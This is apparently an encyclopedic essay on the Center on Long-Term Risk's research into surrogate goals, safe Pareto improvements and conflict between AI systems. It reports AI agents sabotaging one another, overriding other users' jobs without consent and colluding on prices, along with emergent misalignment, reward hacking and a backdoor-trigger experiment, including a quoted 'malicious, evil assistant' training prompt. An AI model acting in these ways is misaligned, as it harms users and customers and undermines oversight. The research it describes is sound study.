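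So the rival must believe that the AI really dislikes the cube. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. If the AI spent nothing on preventing cubes, observers would have little reason to believe it disliked cubes, but spending a lot would waste resources. He suggests that developers might avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

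Private information creates another problem. If the rival secretly knows that it would lose only 3 units by torturing simulated people, its expected gain from threatening to do so is 16.8, so it ignores the cube. Baumann notes that the AI could make the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but this weakens its bargaining position. In the example, the AI would have to give in to cube threats just over 62 per cent of the time instead of 60.

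The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how firmly to resist threats cares about the outcome. If its makers set that policy before giving it the goal, knowing that any threats will be harmless, they may demand more than they otherwise would, which gives other parties less reason to cooperate.

The example also assumes that the rival wants resources and would rather not carry out a threat. A rival that wanted people to suffer would not accept a glass cube as a substitute.

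### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in a 2021 paper on players who delegate a game to representatives. Their safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that no player ends up worse off than in the original, however the representatives would have played it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a broader definition. A rule f that changes the parties' original strategies p is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p under consideration, each party does at least as well under f(p) as under p. The parties therefore do not need to agree on what a fair deal would be.

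In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 per cent share of those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the result is catastrophe. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands but agree that if negotiations fail, each will try to take control without using a doomsday device, which makes the conflict less destructive. In another version, the parties would simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting one.

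Parties may refuse a fail-safe measure even when it would benefit them all. Each may fear that the other will bargain harder once failure becomes less harmful, or they may insist on different measures and so recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and two colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each party prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The proof relies on assumptions about the parties' beliefs and on their ability to verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. Oesterheld has also pointed out that a measure that improves on the parties' default behaviour may still be worse for one of them than some third option.

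DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but he sees a reason to work on them now, which is that early AIs or their developers might make commitments that rule them out. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, because no one would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible, and he thinks the added risk would be minimal. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a misaligned AI could misuse that discretion.

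In 2025, CLR began drafting policies that would make AI companies' future systems more likely to use these improvements, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It also studied when promoting them might backfire. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a February 2026 workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that look for plainly bad behaviour in existing models. CLR included both in DiGiovanni's agenda, published in April, and has since reported initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It said a staff shortage was holding the work back.

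### Harmful personas in language models

CLR also began experimenting on language models. In its *2025 Plans*, it considered studying how models acquire personas, or characteristic patterns of behaviour, because this might help explain tendencies that contribute directly to s-risks. It also wanted a research topic that would build its reputation with AI laboratories and other safety researchers.

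Much of the work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three sets of examples. One contained insecure computer code, another contained reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it properly), and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times and repeated the training three times. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. After removing incoherent answers, the researchers counted scores below 50 as misaligned.

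All three sets made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned. In a separate report on the same kind of data, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* gives an average of 15.9 per cent misaligned answers after training on unpopular tastes. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Tan and colleagues reduced the problem with inoculation prompting. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removed it for testing. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. The rate of misaligned answers fell substantially in all three cases, and to nearly zero for insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habit of writing insecure code, but they did not become broadly malicious. Inoculation resembles Gloor's graceful failures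 in that the training is still flawed but its consequences are milder.

A simpler experiment shows how selective the method can be. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training instruction told it to respond in Spanish, the model later answered 75 per cent of test questions in capitalised English. When the instruction told it to use capitals, the model later answered 96 per cent in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation. Both tests included a request to be concise. Without that request, the first figure fell to 35 per cent and the second rose to 100.

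The wording of the instruction also matters. In the insecure-code experiment, "You are evil" was much less effective than instructions containing the word "malicious". A similar-looking instruction that did not mention faulty code had no protective effect. The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples containing a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. They largely disabled the trigger with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without knowing what the trigger was.

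Inoculation does not remove the harmful behaviour from the model. Telling an inoculated model that it was evil brought the misalignment back, and even the instruction "You write secure code" did so to some extent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists later experiments in which inoculation also weakened traits researchers wanted to keep. Varying the wording of the instruction restored those traits, but also some of the unwanted ones. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, not reinforcement learning. CLR reports that Anthropic has since found inoculation effective against reward hacking and the resulting misalignment.

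These experiments are evidence that a model can acquire harmful tendencies nobody intended, even from examples with no harmful content. They also complicate Gloor's distinction between near misses and uncontrolled AI. He expected an uncontrolled AI's goals to have little to do with sentient beings unless its design resembled a brain. But a language model learns from human writing, so if its training goes wrong, it may adopt a recognisably human form of malice.

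But the experiments measure written answers to eight questions, and a model that writes something cruel may have no lasting aim to be cruel. They do not test whether a powerful AI would keep a cruel persona while pursuing plans in the world, or whether it would create minds capable of suffering, so they cannot provide a probability of astronomical suffering.

CLR's research on spitefulness comes closer to the motives that would make an AI harm others as an end in itself. In 2025 it investigated whether models become spiteful after reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It had not published the results by the time of its annual review.

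## From public advocacy to research on conflict between AI systems

In 2015 FRI was a small part of EAF. By 2020 FRI's subject had become the whole organisation's purpose, and EAF had handed over or stopped expanding nearly all its other work.

For 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation planned to build the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries, raise money for other charities, and run FRI. It set aside CHF 318,188 for FRI, a third of its CHF 953,679 budget. FRI still did "advocacy and research", and its research topics ranged from population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new lives, to worst-case AI safety. The poker industry had given about €3 million since 2014, but extra fundraising effort no longer brought in much more, and attempts to copy the fundraising model in e-sports and finance had failed.

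A year later the Effective Altruism Foundation made s-risks from AI its top priority. It began transferring community building to other groups and stopped prioritising the expansion of its fundraising. It budgeted $925,000 for 2019, enough for about 12 full-time posts. EAF explained that its old fundraising methods were badly suited to the opportunities it now valued most, such as individual scholars and little-known research groups, and admitted that it had been too slow to act on this. It also regretted not having published a research agenda, which would probably have helped its staff and outsiders to coordinate. When a reader asked how its research differed from similar organisations' work, EAF cited its philosophical focus, which in practice meant studying conflict involving AI systems.

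EAF then moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where it hoped to attract and keep staff more easily and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. Its 2020 budget was $994,000 for only 7.4 full-time posts, or about $134,000 per post, up from about $77,000. EAF attributed the increase to London's cost of living and the loss of its free office space. It could afford the move partly because Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had granted it $1 million over two years. In early 2020, it also replaced both of its names, EAF and the Foundational Research Institute, with CLR. People confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and EAF had come to think "Foundational Research Institute" too grandiose for the work it did.

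Publishing remained a weakness, and for three years outsiders had little finished work by which to judge the new strategy. In 2019 EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers among workshop participants, but missed its goals for finished written research. It had also failed to foresee how much the new focus would change its employees' daily work. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, staff listed ten public pieces, but again described the year's successes mostly as capacity and internal progress.

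### The communication guidelines

EAF also gave up much of its public moral advocacy. Until 2018, people working on s-risks and people working on extinction had collaborated little, and EAF thought its research had received less attention as a result. After asking others in effective altruism for feedback, it decided to do more research on reducing s-risks instead, which it considered more pressing anyway. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, on two matching sets of guidelines for writing about the distant future.

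In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that readers might try to cause human extinction if they held three beliefs at once: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that people should maximise expected value as they themselves judge it, even when this conflicts with common-sense morality, and that people should act on their ideas literally and inventively. EAF already argued against the second belief, and the third was a core idea of effective altruism, so Vollmer and colleagues proposed to advocate the first one less. They thought that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, and that even the suspicion of such plans could exclude their community from work on AI alignment.

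They therefore asked authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how bad the future could be overall. Authors who still wanted to discuss that larger question should go "beyond academic norms" to present the best opposing arguments. These authors should also promote compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, but choose honesty wherever it conflicted with cooperation. The requests applied to everything from personal blogs to scholarly publications.

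In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked authors on the other side to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to state contestable assumptions, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways to prevent astronomical harm where this suited the audience. Open Philanthropy, Bostrom, MacAskill and several others endorsed the document.

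When EAF made the guidelines public, a commenter on the EA Forum called the exchange uneven. The commenter argued that classical utilitarians give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since they already have reason to care about it, whereas suffering-focused authors had to cast doubt on their own values. EAF replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and stating one's views honestly, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the people it had consulted approved.

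Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked at FRI, made a graver charge. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have awarded EAF its $1 million grant in July 2019 without EAF's guidelines. He had received both documents privately that same month. Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant, and the guidelines suggested citing works by several of his colleagues and his dissertation, which argues that the future has astronomically great expected value. Knutsson also reports that one of EAF's directors asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. He acknowledges that he lacks conclusive evidence for every point, and he does not accuse EAF's staff of malice. In a note that November, he writes that EAF declined to answer his questions about the grant.

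Most readers who discussed Knutsson's essay under the forum post *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* were unconvinced. One thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world, and complained that Knutsson had not given those he accused a chance to respond.

EAF conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It also expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example, though this is not evidence that the grant was conditional on them. The guidelines asked authors to do much more than condemn violence. The case for working on s-risks depends partly on how good or bad the future is likely to be, and when authors avoid that question, both optimists and pessimists have fewer arguments to test. CLR planned to evaluate the guidelines at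 the end of 2020, then postponed the review.

### Why capable agents might fight

The missing research agenda appeared in December 2019 as a series of forum posts by Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom EAF had hired part-time. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asks how to prevent disastrous failures of cooperation once AI changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

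EAF thought that s-risks could arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and that conflict was among the most important and neglected causes. An AI that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to prefer their suffering to their absence. But it might make the kind of threats that surrogate goals are meant to deflect, and these threats give it more leverage the more its target cares about suffering. EAF therefore suspected that threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. This could be true only if agents sometimes carry out their threats, because a successful threat takes resources from the victim but creates no suffering by itself.

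Carrying out a threat is wasteful, as war is, so rational agents should prefer to settle. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cause each of them losses worth 20. Both know that the first would win with a probability of 60 per cent. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they divide the territory 60 to 40, each gains 20 compared with fighting. If they cannot divide it, they can draw lots with the same odds. For this reason Clifton, who takes his explanations of war from the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that indivisible prizes are a main cause.

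Private information is a more serious obstacle. If each country has secret weapons and believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 75 − 20 = 55 from fighting. A peaceful split would have to give them 110 in total, but there is only 100 to divide. They could compare weapons, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has reason to believe the other. Peace would be possible again if war did 30 in damage to each country instead of 20, because each would then expect only 45 from fighting.

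Agents may also be unable to trust a settlement. A country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack early, because the rival cannot commit to honouring a bargain once it is stronger. AI might make promises easier to trust. If two programs can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate only if the other is an exact copy of itself. This makes cooperation stable even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player would otherwise do better by betraying the other. But the ability to read each other's code would also make threats more credible. Clifton compares the danger to two drivers heading for a collision, each wanting to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window.

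Even agents that know all the facts and can keep their word may fight over what is fair. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of resources. One thinks the larger share should go to whoever contributed more, and the other thinks it should go to whoever needs more. Each deserves 60 by its own standard. Before hearing from the other, each commits irrevocably to taking 60 and to fighting if it is refused. Their demands total 120, so they fight. If the fight destroys 70 units and they share the rest equally, each gets 15. Either would have done better to accept 40 if it had learned of the other's commitment before making its own.

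Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other rejects a split chosen by a recognised rule of fair division. This works if both agents use the same rule, but he concedes that it fails if they use different ones. A cruder remedy, shrinking incompatible demands in proportion, would give both agents reason to ask for more. Two demands for 60 would become 50 each, but an agent that demanded 80 against the other's 60 would get about 57.

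*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) points out that researchers usually test cooperation between AI systems in games with one cooperative outcome that every player can accept, while real negotiations often have several. Developers who train their systems separately may give them incompatible norms, much as governments disagree about what is fair in climate policy.

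In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) treats the developers as players in a game, whose moves are the systems they release. Ideally, they would agree on what counts as a good outcome, and none would gain by releasing a different design. Even then, their systems could clash by following different strategies, each of which would work well if every system used it. CLR concluded that developers might reduce this risk by coordinating on certain aspects of their systems.

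### Questions for governments

EAF's 2015 policy paper recommended measures to politicians, including safer products and international research, while Clifton mostly posed questions for researchers. One is whether a single dominant AI power would be safer than several. It would have no equal to fight, but studies of international relations suggest the answer is not so simple, and a dominant power with cruel goals would face no opposition. Another question is when transparency helps. A country that watches its rival closely can catch it building a doomsday device, but transparency can also encourage reckless commitments. In a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

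Clifton proposes looking for lessons in nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members may observe one another's military activities from the air. He also warns that understanding commitment better might make threats more effective. Mannino and colleagues had feared that competition would make developers careless, but Clifton was more concerned with what the developers' finished systems might do to one another.

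The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop in Paris, makes more concrete proposals: standard identifiers for AI agents, registries of models, and tests of how agents behave when they interact. Identifiers would help establish who is responsible for an agent, but they would not settle how two agents should divide 100 units. Tests might show in advance which systems are likely to fight over the units.

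### Malevolence and CLR's later direction

Better bargaining offers little protection against someone who wants others to suffer. In early 2020 Althaus and Baumann published a forum post on long-term risks from malevolent people, and the Center on Long-Term Risk made malevolence its second focus area for 2021. It planned to study how a preference for causing suffering might arise in AI systems as well as humans, but was unsure how important this was compared with conflict. Its 2021 budget was $1.83 million, nearly twice the previous year's, for 13.7 full-time posts.

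By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had narrowed both lines of work. It continued to study malevolence through experiments on spite and malicious personas, while its work on conflict centred on safe Pareto improvements. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August. For 2026 CLR sought $400,000, partly to hire up to three more experimental researchers. It also wanted to identify the conditions in which its own proposals would be safe to use. Much of its work on those conditions remains unpublished, so outsiders still cannot check some of the reasoning behind its priorities.

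### What groups of AI agents do

When Clifton wrote his agenda, he had to discuss conflict between AI agents in fairly abstract terms. By 2026, researchers could set capable agents to work side by side and observe how they interacted.

The closest match to his concerns is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model the researchers tried, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out and then relented.

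The agents had a simple kind of private information, in that each knew its own instructions and mistook the others' for hostility. Many truces came after the agents explained their goals and asked a human to intervene. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had to give them a theory of bargaining. However, copies of one model are likely to agree on what counts as a reasonable resolution, while systems from rival developers may not.

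*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team with one agent per user. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four simulated settings. In one, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, against 64 per cent for the single agent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the group usually scored higher when they did.

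Much of this looks like poor organisation rather than conflict, since no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. In another setting, four users' agents competed to get software fixes accepted before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value. When the researchers added a leader, gave everyone the same order of priority and had the leader drop the last item, the teams reached 97 per cent and overtook the single agent. This result gives some support to Clifton's hope that a shared rule can prevent waste, but the researchers supplied the rule here, whereas rival companies or governments would have to agree on one.

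The losses in these studies were things like unfinished jobs and missed medical appointments. Neither study measured suffering or tested threats against something the victim cares about. The studies make it more believable that AI agents will waste resources when their instructions clash, but they provide little evidence of how often such clashes would hurt people on a large scale.

Agents can also fail because they are too much alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow a tip about which road to take. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

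In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. They completed an average of 6.00 with the model Sol and 5.04 with Gemini. Giving each agent a different number raised both averages to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, the averages were 5.12 with Sol and 5.50 with Gemini. Developers who made their systems more alike to give them a common idea of fairness might therefore make this second kind of failure worse.

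Cooperation between agents can also harm others. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched each other's prices through a public listing. In a real market, customers would have paid more as a result. Two powerful AIs could likewise avoid a war and still mistreat the minds they used as tools, so peaceful bargaining would prevent only the suffering that conflict would have caused.
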